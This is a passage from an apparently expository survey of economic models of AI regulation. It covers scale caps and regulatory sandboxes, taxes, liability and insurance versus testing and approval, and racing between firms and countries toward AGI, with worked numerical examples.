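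Policies that impose the same cap but also reward firms for reaching it, for example with a subsidy, give the same worst-case guarantee. Suppose the regulator's evidence has led it to allow a full release, but the developer has private evidence that the chance of harm is 55%. Without a reward, the developer would expect to lose 10 and would stop. A promised reward of 20 would persuade it to go ahead, at an expected loss to society of 340. The regulator would then cancel the reward if it could. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy that combines the best guarantee with time-consistency.

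The earlier paper has a similar result for learning by doing alone. It also compares the hard limit without taxes with every other policy that has the same guarantee and doesn't switch back and forth between taxing and rewarding growth. It shows that the hard limit does at least as well as each of these policies with every kind of firm, and better with some kinds.

This matters for regulatory sandboxes, schemes that let firms test new products under lighter rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed the first for financial technology in 2015, and more than 50 jurisdictions had versions by 2020. Some limit how many customers a firm may serve until it convinces the regulator that the product is beneficial. Clinical trials similarly enrol more patients in each phase. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that the British scheme led firms to raise 15% more capital. The legal scholar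 Hilary Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds evidence that participating firms benefit, but not enough to establish whether anyone else does. The theory suggests that such schemes could fail if regulators promote the firms they have selected, because this support acts as a subsidy and makes those firms slower to stop when they see bad news.

Time-consistency means that a regulator who cares about social welfare has no good reason to drop the policy. Lobbying, an election or a new government with other aims could still end it.

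### Time to reduce the harm

A technology can also become safer over time, as researchers find technical solutions and governments write new rules. When Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model, the best policy is still a speed limit, with a cap that accounts for the expected improvement.

In the example, safety work can make waiting worthwhile even if nobody learns anything. Suppose it has a 10% chance each year of making a harmful system safe, but nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. The planner should release the system after 15 years, when the chance of harm has fallen from 20% to about 4%. This plan is worth 32 today, whereas waiting without safety work was worth nothing.

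The 5% trial is still much better because most systems are safe and the trial identifies them within a year. If safety work starts after a trial has found harm and the planner can see when it succeeds, the plan's value rises from 69 to about 81. Early restraint becomes more valuable if harms are harder to fix once many people depend on the technology.

### What the theorems leave open

According to the theorems, the cap should follow the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. The regulator still has to work out that path. To do so, it needs to estimate the danger and the size of the benefits and harms, and to forecast how quickly evidence will arrive at each scale. The 5% cap in the example was right only because a trial of that size was assumed to reveal the harm, and nobody has comparable numbers for advanced AI.

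The best policy also depends on what the regulator can learn. Suppose only the developer sees the trial results. The regulator's estimate would stay at 20%, and the policy with the best guarantee would be a permanent ban, worth zero. Allowing the trial and then a full release would be worth 69 if the developer learned the truth, because a developer who knew the system was harmful would stop. It would be worth −57 if the developer learned nothing. A regulator with good reason to trust the developer's tests would therefore give up a lot by planning for the worst case.

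Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that the sacrifice is small if the regulator learns quickly, and that if it learns slowly, policies without a limit risk enormous losses. They also show that a regulator that gives weight to a wide range of possibilities about what firms know and want should set a hard limit at some scale, even if it maximises the average payoff instead of the worst-case payoff. But this doesn't imply that the limit should be as strict as one chosen for the worst case. Requiring firms to report test results, as regulators do for clinical trials, would help more directly, because the regulator could raise the limit when the evidence is good.

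It is also unclear what the cap should measure, because the models represent scale with a single number. The first version of the earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo suggests using the number of calculations used to train a model for AI, and how widely firms have rolled out a product for finance. But a modest AI system could still reach a billion people under a cap on training, and a company could still run a powerful system only for itself if the cap applied to users. The later version of that paper allows limits on several dimensions at once, but only for a regulator who learns nothing over time.

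Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call to pause the training of large AI systems seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. Their theorems do not imply this judgement about the evidence. In their earlier model, the same kind of evidence, a run of years without disaster, makes a weakly optimistic firm go too far.

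## Can taxes and liability replace testing and approval?

Trials, caps and bans all require a regulator to decide how many people may use an AI system. Taxes and liability, economists' traditional remedies for an externality, leave that decision to the developer but make it pay for the harm. In the earlier example, full liability was enough to make the developer shelve the system. The regulator does not need to estimate the benefits, and a developer that finds a cheap way to make its system safer keeps the savings.

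In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator who does not know what it costs firms to reduce harm should set a price, such as a tax, rather than a quantity, such as a cap. A tax lets firms with high costs do less, but a slightly wrong tax can lead to far too much harm. The expected advantage of the tax over the cap is σ²(c − b)/2c², where σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs, c is how steeply the cost of each further reduction rises, and b is how steeply its benefit falls. The cap is better when b is larger than c. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), which takes its title from Weitzman's article, considers a regulator who does not know how costs and benefits are related and wants the best guarantee. That regulator should fix a quantity, because under any flexible scheme firms might do least when reducing harm matters most.

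### A developer who is more optimistic than society

Guerreiro and colleagues cite disagreement between developers and regulators about the danger as another reason for limiting quantities. AI pioneers disagree too. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have called such fears overblown.

Their model has two periods, the short run and the long run. In the first, a developer releases an AI system to everyone or runs a beta test on a limited number of users. In the second, the developer releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. Harm falls on the whole population and grows in proportion to the number of users. If n people use the system in the first period, the chance of learning about the harm is

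(n/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that makes learning certain. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so the first few users reveal the most.

If the system does more good than harm on average, society should release it at once. Otherwise the best test size is

n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ. Here N is the population, and Λ is the expected second-period gain from knowing the truth divided by the expected first-period loss, both per user.

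Suppose that in each period, full use of the system brings 100 in benefits and also causes 800 in harm if the system is harmful. The two periods count equally. Society puts the chance that the system is harmful at 20%, and the developer puts it at 5%. The developer collects all the benefits and bears none of the harm unless the law makes it pay. Let κ equal the whole population and α equal 0.1, so that a test on 1% of people has a 63% chance of revealing whether the system is harmful and a test on 10% has a 79% chance.

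Society expects full use to lose 60 in the first period and knowing the truth to be worth 80 in the second. Λ is therefore 80/60, and the best test covers 10.7% of the population. This test has an 80% chance of revealing the truth, so the plan is worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.107 × 60, or 57.6.

| Policy | Share of people using the system in the first period | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | −120 |
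| Permanent ban | 0% | 0 |
| Tax on realised harm | 100% | 20 |
| Tax on expected harm | 12.9% | 57.4 |
| Test, then approve or withdraw | 10.7% | 57.6 |

### Why the taxes fall short

A tax on realised harm works like full liability. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this tax leads to the right decisions about testing and release if the developer and society hold the same beliefs. But a developer who puts the chance of harm at 5% expects to pay only 40 in tax on a full release and keep 60, so it skips the test. Any developer who puts the chance below 12.5% would do the same. The tax is still far better than no rule, because a developer who has to pay will withdraw the system once it proves harmful.

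A tax on expected harm uses the regulator's estimate instead. In the first period, the regulator charges 160 for full use and proportionally less for a test. The developer faces the same first-period loss as society but is too optimistic about the test result. If the test reveals the truth, the developer expects a profitable release 95% of the time, while society expects one 80% of the time. The developer therefore tests on 12.9% of people instead of 10.7%.

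This excess reduces the value to society by only 0.1 in the example, but it matters more when the disagreement is wider. If society put the chance of harm at 80% and the developer still put it at 5%, the developer would test on 1.1% of people instead of 0.2%, and the plan's value would fall from 9.7 to 6.7.

A regulator who knew the developer's belief could correct the test size by adjusting the charge. In the original case, this would mean raising it from 160 to 171. But a charge of 171 would lead a developer who shared society's belief to test on only 8.8% of people. The regulator couldn't learn developers' beliefs by asking them, because optimists would pay more and so would pretend to be pessimists.

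Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two stages. The regulator first either allows a full release or limits the developer to a test of a given size. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and ignores most of the harm to others, so every developer releases as widely as the regulator allows. The rule achieves the first best without the regulator needing to know what any developer believes.

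The result does not rule out every tax. A tax that took all of a developer's revenue unless the developer served exactly the right number of users would work equally well, but it would effectively be a cap.

Developers sometimes run limited releases voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations before any wider release, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of the testing in their economic model. But a developer that ignores harm to others will still test on too many people or release too readily afterwards.

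### When users misjudge the harm to themselves

The harms discussed so far fall on people other than the user. AI can also harm its users, for example if students who rely on a chatbot remember less of what they study. Users who expect such harm will pay less for the system, which gives the developer a reason to reduce it. That incentive is weaker when users overlook the harm, because they still pay the full price.

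Suppose everyone agrees that the system's expected harm to others is 80, and the system also does 30 of harm to its users. Its benefits to users are worth 100, so informed users would pay 70. A developer liable for the harm to others would then expect to lose 10, the same as society, and would not release the system. If users overlook the harm to themselves, the developer can charge 100 and expects to gain 20, so it releases the system even though society still loses 10. Replacing liability with a tax above 100 would stop the release, and a tax of 110, which covers both kinds of harm, would make the developer's expected payoff equal to society's again.

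The two-stage rule still reaches the first best if the regulator counts both kinds of harm. But the regulator must now decide when people are wrong about what is good for them, which is harder to establish than fraud or a cyberattack.

### What if the regulator is wrong, slow or captured?

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, so in their model the regulator's estimate is correct by definition. If the developer were right that the chance of harm is 5%, the two-stage rule would be worth 82 and a tax on realised harm would be worth 155, because the tax would allow an immediate release. The rule is better than the tax only if the true chance of harm is above about 15%.

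The exact size of the test matters much less. A test on 1% of people would be worth 50 and one on 30% would be worth 53, compared with 57.6 at the best size. How much a small test reveals matters more. If α were 0.5, a test on 1% of people would have only a 10% chance of revealing the truth. The best test would then cover 44% of people and be worth 27, not much more than the 20 from taxing realised harm.

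Slow approval also reduces the rule's value. If the regulator took half of the second period to approve a safe system, the value would drop to 26. If approval took more than about three-fifths of the period, the tax on realised harm would do better.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, raises the possibility that by the time the regulator learns how harmful AI is, it may no longer be able to act. People learn about AI's harms as the industry grows, but growth also gives the industry money, jobs and allies that it can use to block new rules. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. A legislature could protect the regulator by creating an independent AI agency before the industry becomes powerful. It could also keep the richest parts of the industry in separate companies from the parts that employ many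 people or have public sympathy.

If the industry could force approval whatever the test showed, the two-stage rule would be worth −66 in the example. Adding a tax on realised harm would raise this to about 46, because the developer would withdraw a system the test had shown to be harmful. Society would lose only when the test revealed nothing. Liability is therefore a useful safeguard against a weak regulator, even where it cannot replace testing.

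Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability can be the better tool when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small and courts can trace harm to its source. They see the American approach as closer to liability and the European Union's as closer to testing and approval. In the published version of his paper on the direction of innovation, Gans similarly concludes that the best policy depends critically on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits.

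### Firms that know more than the regulator

A regulator who lacks information could ask the firms for it. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows why competition can make their answers less useful. In the model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology that would replace an existing market dominated by one firm, the incumbent. The firm with the best new product would take the whole new market. All the firms know how good each firm's product would be, but the regulator knows only the probabilities.

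If the incumbent is the only firm, it recommends approval exactly when the new product is better than the old one, so the regulator can follow its advice. When there are competitors, the incumbent recommends approval only if it would also win the new market. Each competitor earns nothing unless it wins, so it recommends approval whenever it would win, even if its product is harmful, and the regulator learns nothing about safety from its recommendation.

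Suppose each firm's new product has a 50% chance of being better than the existing one, and the regulator approves a new product only if the incumbent recommends it. With n firms, the chance that the best new product is an improvement is 1 − 0.5^n. The incumbent has that product in only one case out of n.

| Number of firms | Chance that the technology is an improvement | Chance that the regulator approves it |
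|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

More competition thus improves the technology but makes approval less likely. With enough firms, however, a regulator who can tolerate some risk will start to approve the technology by default. The regulator then approves too much rather than too little, because competitors keep asking for approval and it lets some harmful products through.

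A regulator who follows an incumbent's advice may look corrupt but not be. In the 1930s the radio company RCA told the American regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM stations and with television. The regulator restricted FM, which delayed its spread by well over a decade. Callander and Li suggest that a regulator could get more honest advice from the incumbent by delaying competition in the new market, so that the incumbent has less to fear from approval.

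Callander and Li's model applies only to claims that the regulator cannot check. It excludes technologies for which firms can provide hard evidence or run small experiments, so a compulsory beta test can avoid the problem if it produces such evidence. A test may not always do so, however, since the painkiller OxyContin passed clinical trials that did not reveal the addiction epidemic that followed.

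### Why firms may not look for harm

Firms may also choose not to find out whether their products are harmful. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. Investigation makes the product less likely to succeed. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market, when it may investigate, fine the firm or ban the product.

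Suppose the product is worth 1 to consumers and earns the firm a profit of 1, so that it benefits society if its harm is below 2. The regulator cares only about consumers and would ban a product with a known harm of 1.5, although allowing it would leave society better off by 0.5. If the firm had to pay consumers a fine of at least 0.5, the regulator would allow the product. In the model, fines, limits on the regulator's budget and rules about banning products without proof can together make all of the regulator's decisions efficient.

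But Figueroa and colleagues prove that the firm then spends nothing on investigating harm. If the expected harm is below 2, an efficient regulator leaves the product on the market while the harm is unknown, so a discovery can only bring the firm a fine or a ban. If the expected harm is above 2, the regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is low. Showing this would still earn the firm nothing, because the fine needed to make the regulator investigate enough takes the firm's whole profit.

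Making the firm investigate requires accepting worse decisions by the regulator. In one set of simulations, when expected harm is 1.49, the firm would ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation, but under the best available rules it spends nothing. When expected harm is 2.46, the best rules allow bans without proof and let the firm keep part of its profit. The firm then spends 46% on investigation, close to the ideal 50%, but the regulator's own chance of discovering the harm is 45%, well below the ideal 64%. When expected harm is below the benefit to consumers, no combination of these tools makes the firm investigate.

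A strict ban on any product whose harm is unknown would instead lead the firm to investigate too much if the regulator did not investigate and fines left the firm some profit. In a simple case where each unit of resources adds equally to the chance of success, the firm would spend half its resources on investigation.

These results strengthen the case for compulsory tests, since fines alone give firms a reason to avoid learning about faults. The model may overstate the problem for AI because it concerns products that firms cannot easily change. A developer who can retrain an AI system has more to gain from finding a fault early. But the model also assumes that firms publish whatever they find. If firms could hide bad results, the regulator would have less information.

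### When the damage exceeds the developer's wealth

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a developer whose payments cannot exceed its revenue. Under that limit, a release in the example earns the developer 100 if the system is safe and nothing if it is harmful. Even a developer who agreed that the chance of harm was 20% would expect to earn 80 and would release the system. Liability would stop the release only if the developer could pay at least 500, including the 100 in revenue.

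The limit on what the developer can pay also weakens a tax on expected harm. The charge for full use would fall from 160 to 100, so a test of any size would cost the developer nothing, and the developer would test on everyone. The two-stage rule does not depend on the developer's wealth.

Compulsory insurance can help because the developer pays a premium before any harm occurs. An insurer who put the chance of harm at 20% would charge at least 160 to cover the full 800, so the developer would not release the system. The premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not the developer's, so insurance can also correct for an optimistic developer. But if the law required cover for only 160 of the 800, the premium would be about 32, and a developer with no other assets would go ahead.

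Insurance can also make developers careless, since someone else pays for the harm. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if insurers do enough to counter this, for example by inspecting their customers and charging careful ones less. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Critics have found other cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged firms to complete checklists instead of reducing risk.

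Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds little evidence that the largest AI developers are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause. Commercial insurance for a single company appears to be limited to about $20 billion, so it would add little to what these developers could already lose. It could do more to make smaller developers careful. Trout supports insuring the large developers because of other problems, such as overconfident founders and safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it. A shared insurer could fund such research, as American car insurers fund research on crash safety.

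Trout therefore recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not everyday accidents. A specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would provide the cover. No developer could meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Developers are unlikely to arrange this voluntarily. Ordinary policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

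Such catastrophes are hard to insure because many customers can suffer losses at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) separates an AI provider's ordinary claims from those caused by a fault in a shared model. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, each with expected ordinary claims of $1,000 a year. The $10 million total is fairly predictable. A 1% chance that a faulty update costs every customer $100,000 adds another $10 million to the average cost, but if the fault occurs, the losses total $1 billion in a single year. Adding more customers of the same provider does not spread this risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the largest possible loss.

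*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* recommends private insurance for ordinary harms and a public or pooled fund for failures that affect many customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes other ways to fund compensation, including catastrophe bonds, whose investors take on part of the risk, and a rule that makes the rest of the industry compensate victims when the responsible firm cannot. The rule would give developers a reason to watch one another, but a careful developer might have to pay for a competitor's mistake.

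Moving liability from the businesses that use an AI model to the company that provides it may not make the model safer, even if the provider can pay the damages. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes one case in which the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, so investment in safety and every firm's profits stay the same. In other cases the move can raise or lower investment in safety, depending on how safety affects each firm's costs.

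Insurance cannot compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout suggests that the government could still charge developers a premium based on the risk and spend the money on safety. The premium would work as a tax on expected harm, so the government would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

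## Do restrictions help when firms or countries are racing?

A developer that pauses for a test may lose its market to a competitor, and a government that restricts its own laboratories may fall behind a hostile country. Both therefore have a reason to give up some safety to be first. Whether a restriction helps depends on how the remaining competitors respond.

An early model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, call it a foundational framework. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety costs speed, so the winner is the team with the highest score for ability minus safety.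 In the simplest version nobody knows how able any team is, and every ability between 0 and μ is equally likely. Each of n teams then chooses

s = μ/(n × e)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The symbol e stands for enmity. It is 0 for a team that does not mind who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When e is 1 and μ is 2, two teams choose complete safety, four accept a 50% chance of disaster, and eight accept a 75% chance. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut raises the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams.

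A race does not always justify regulation. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds that when teams can win quickly, those that ignore safety come first at society's expense, which seems to call for regulation. When the race takes longer, society sometimes benefits if teams take more risks than they would choose on their own.

### Speed against safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and AGI, once built, is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

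A small model with invented numbers gives the same pattern. The first firm to reach AGI gains 200 if nothing goes wrong. A catastrophe costs every firm 100, including any that did not take part. If a firm that puts a share a of its resources into speed wins the race, the chance of a catastrophe is also a. One firm that put everything into speed would need two years on average, and the discount rate ρ is 5%. A firm's expected payoff is

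R × [200a(1 − a) − 100 × Σa²] / (ρ + R × Σa)

where R is 0.5 a year and Σ adds up all the firms. The table shows the outcome when no firm can gain by changing its own split.

| Number of firms | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Risk with half the resources per firm | Risk with normal resources | Risk with double the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +147 | 21.6% | 17.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 | +46 | 27.9% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
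| 4 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | −21 | 36.6% | 36.7% | 36.8% |

Speeding up brings AGI forward for any firm, but a firm with rivals also takes the prize from one of them, so it accepts more risk than a single firm would for the same gain in speed. The average wait for AGI falls from 11 years with one firm to eight months with eight firms.

With eight firms, each expects to lose from AGI's arrival but races anyway. A firm in the race expects a discounted loss of 20. If it dropped out and the other seven carried on as before, its expected loss would rise to 35, because it would still face the risk but could no longer win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

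A common rule would let AI companies slow down without falling behind, which may explain why some ask for regulation while spending heavily on the race. They can want such a rule even if they care only about their own payoffs. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a warning from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki days after the company released its GPT-6 Astra model. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

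The effect of adding competitors depends on the kind of danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that everyone is safe until some player's activity passes an unknown threshold. Competition still makes the situation dangerous in this model, but adding players beyond the first two makes them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium, so a rule that restrained only the others would do little.

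### Four policies for a race between firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that four policies can raise welfare in some circumstances: reducing the number of firms, regulating resources, making binding commitments and running a cautious public project.

Reducing the number of firms has the largest effect in the small model. If two firms merge and pool their resources, the risk falls from 27% to 14%, and the average wait for AGI rises from under four years to about seven. But the benefits of AGI come later, and the merged firm may charge high prices or have the political power that worries Callander. The lower risk alone therefore doesn't show that the merger raises welfare.

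Limits on computing power can make AGI riskier when there are few firms. The model's *critical market size* is the number of firms at which AGI's arrival is worth nothing to them, which is four in the example. When there are fewer firms than this, they want AGI soon, so they make up part of the delay caused by a limit by moving resources from safety to speed. Halving a single firm's resources raises the risk from 18% to 22%, although the average wait for AGI also grows from 11 to 18 years.

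Above the critical size, firms would prefer AGI to come later, which gives them some reason to hold back. One firm's restraint delays AGI by more when everyone has less computing power, so limiting computing power makes restraint more worthwhile and lowers the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that the risk falls, but the size of the fall in this example, only a tenth of a percentage point, comes from the invented numbers.

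This result concerns the risk when AGI arrives, and it leaves out that safety knowledge might grow with time, as it does in Bostrom's timing model. If the extra seven years made AGI much safer, the limit could help even with a single firm. Dziuda suggested to UChicago Harris that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and speed.

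A binding commitment can help the firm that makes it. In the example with two firms, each puts 27% of its resources into speed and expects a payoff of 39.1. If one firm commits to 20%, the other cuts its share to 25% because it no longer has to go so fast to compete. The risk falls to 23%. The committed firm now expects a payoff of 39.4, and its rival expects 49.5.

The commitment works only if the rival believes it. If the rival kept its share at 27%, the cautious firm's payoff would fall to 36.6. A government could therefore help just by making voluntary promises enforceable. Since the rival gains far more than the firm that commits, each firm would prefer the other to commit first.

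A public project can lower the risk by winning the race safely or by changing how private firms behave. Suppose a government laboratory has the same resources as each firm but puts only 10% of its resources into speed. If private firms gain nothing when the laboratory wins, they race slightly harder, but the total risk still falls from 27% to 25%. If a safe public success is worth 100 to each firm, perhaps because the laboratory licenses its system to them, they slow down and the risk falls to 23%.

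### When should firms release their systems?

Firms that have finished their systems also compete over when to release them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each release a system immediately or test it first and decide later. In their model, firms can release too early or too late.

In a simple example, two firms have built similar systems, and there is a 20% chance that both are dangerous. A safe system earns its firm 50 a year. A dangerous one costs its firm 250 in damages before it is withdrawn, so releasing without testing loses 10 on average in the first year. A year of testing would reveal any danger. But a firm that releases a year before the other gets 75 of the second year's 100 in profits, which the two would otherwise share equally.

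| This firm's expected payoff | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 40 | 20 |
| Release now | 50 | 30 |

Each firm earns 10 more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and expect 30 each, although they could have had 40 each if both tested. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back.

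Similar technology makes such a race more likely. A firm gains from being early only if both systems are safe, because a rival with a dangerous system would have left the market anyway. Two systems that share the same 20% risk are both safe 80% of the time. If the 20% risks were separate, both systems would be safe 64% of the time, and the gain from releasing early would drop from 10 to 6. Choi and colleagues note that many AI products now build on a few similar models, which makes their risks alike.

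Similar technology can also make firms wait too long. If tests reveal nothing, one firm's release may be the only way for the other to learn whether its own system is safe. Suppose the chance of danger is 30% and an early release brings no lasting advantage. The first firm to release loses 40 on average in the first year and gains 35 in the second, a net loss of 5, so neither releases first. Yet a single release would be worth 30 to the two firms together, because the rival could use the information.

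As the chance of danger rises from a low level, firms in the model go from releasing too early to releasing too late. When the danger is high enough, both firms correctly avoid early release. Better testing makes early release less useful as a source of information, but it also makes each firm less willing to wait for its rival to go first, so it does not steadily reduce these timing errors.

A rule that sets the same earliest release date for both firms solves the first problem and would raise each firm's payoff in the table from 30 to 40. When firms are waiting for each other, the same rule doesn't help and could block a useful early release. In that case, a regulator could instead allow one limited release and require the firm to share what it learns. A shared release date is most useful when testing is informative and being first brings a large advantage.

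Sometimes a firm would wait to release if it expected its rival to wait, and releases early only because it fears losing out if its rival goes first. If a rule sets an earliest release date and each firm believes the other will follow it, neither has a reason to break it.

Choi and colleagues also consider liability. A firm's incentives match society's when the ratio of harm to others to the firm's own liability equals the ratio of benefit to others to the firm's profit. For example, if customers gain 100 for every 50 the firm earns, the firm should pay a third of the total harm. But this aligns only the two firms' joint interests with society's. Each may still want to beat the other, so policy must also reduce the advantage of being first or restrict early releases directly.

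### When only one country restricts AI

No single regulator can set a release date for the whole world. Suppose the two competitors in the small speed-and-safety model are in different countries, and one government bans development. The remaining developer has nobody to beat, so it puts less into speed, and the risk of a catastrophe falls from 27% to 18%. But the payoff to the country with the ban drops from +39 to −11, because it cannot win and still bears the risk. If eight countries were racing, a ban in one would lower the risk only from 36.7% to 36.2%.

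This problem applies to harms that cross borders. A rule about chatbots in schools protects a country's own pupils whatever other countries do.

Abraham and colleagues, at the American research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by doing less to reduce the risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a benefit B later. AGI from an accelerated programme carries extra risks for both countries.

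In a simplified version of their model, a country is certain to win if it alone accelerates, and otherwise each country has an even chance. The table sets A at 100 and B at 20. C is the expected harm to each country if the winner accelerated.

| This country's expected payoff | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace, C = 30 | 60 | −10 |
| Accelerate, C = 30 | 70 | 30 |
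| Normal pace, C = 50 | 60 | −30 |
| Accelerate, C = 50 | 50 | 10 |

When C is 30, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If only one country keeps a normal pace, it gives up the lead and its rival builds a dangerous AGI anyway. If both agreed to slow down, each would gain 10 by breaking the agreement, so they would need inspections and penalties.

When C is 50, each country prefers a normal pace if it expects the other to do the same. An agreement then needs trust more than punishment. A country should keep to a normal pace if it believes that the chance of its rival doing so is above

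(A − B)/(2C)

A country must be at least 80% sure of its rival's cooperation when C is 50, but only 44% sure when C is 90. A greater shared danger therefore makes cooperation easier in this model, if both countries recognise it. Both countries may still accelerate at any C, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate always does better by accelerating too.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases several risks, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that when one country decides to race, its opponents become more likely to race. In the example, these points correspond to a higher C, a smaller gap between A and B, and a rival whose choice depends on one's own.

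### Does a greater danger make countries more careful?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that greater danger will not stop a race already under way. In Tan's model, the first country to deploy AGI gets

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other gets

SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is each country's loss in a catastrophe, I is the cost of deployment and S is the second country's share of the benefits. A country wants to go first when the first payoff is larger. The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out.

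Suppose π is 90%, D is 500, I is 10 and S is zero. Each country would rather lead than follow once V is above 11, but leading has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 67, and the two countries gain on average only if V is above 122. Tan calls the range from 11 to 67 the *suicide region*, because countries deploy AGI there even though they expect to lose by doing so. If D doubled to 1,000, the lower limit of this region would stay at 11 and the upper limit would rise to 122.

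At V = 50, the leader expects to lose 15 and the follower 50, so a country that is sure its rival will deploy wants to deploy first. But if neither deploys, both get zero, so a country that trusts its rival to wait will also wait, as in the RAND example with C at 50. Once V is above 67, a country gains by deploying even if its rival waits. The two countries still lose on average if they race at any V up to 122, so the range from 67 to 122 is a prisoner's dilemma.

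Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. Their countries choose before the race begins, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already accelerating. Timing also determines how a frightening accident would affect a race. The accident may persuade both countries to wait if they can still agree to do so, but if each thinks the other is about to deploy, it has no effect or even speeds them up.

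A larger potential catastrophe speeds countries up when each believes that its own system is safer, because each then wants more strongly to be the one in control. Suppose each country puts the chance that its own AGI is safe at 90% and its rival's at 80%. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of D = 500, going first seems to each country to reduce its expected loss by 50, which is more than the cost of deployment.

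The effect of inspections on a race changes over time. According to Tan, proof that a rival is years from AGI lets the leader take its time, but proof that the leader has nearly finished could push the trailing country to deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the benefits. In the example, the second country would need about 45% of the benefits to delay deployment until V reaches 122.

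Collateral could have the same effect. Each country would deposit money in advance and lose it if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. To match the full social loss, the penalty would have to equal twice D, which Tan accepts is impossible for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still narrow the range in which countries deploy at a loss. But someone independent would have to hold the money, and a government that expected to dominate the world might be willing to lose it.

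### How much is a lead worth?

The arguments for racing also depend on how long a lead would last. RAND warns in a separate report that governments may overreact to a temporary lead or underestimate one that could become permanent. If the second country could catch up within a year or two, the difference between A and B would be small. In the RAND example with C at 30, raising B from 20 to 50 would end the prisoner's dilemma, because accelerating alone would yield 70 and mutual restraint would yield 75.

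A country can also reduce what it would lose by coming second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States more resilient so that it need not enter an all-out race. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Such preparations do not require a rival's agreement, so they may be useful even when a treaty is not achievable.

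A restriction in the leading country may also help a rival catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines whether this makes a disaster more likely. In its model, two countries gain technical knowledge at random over time. In each period, a country can wait, deploy a safer but weaker version of a technology, or deploy a stronger version that is more likely to cause a disaster for both.

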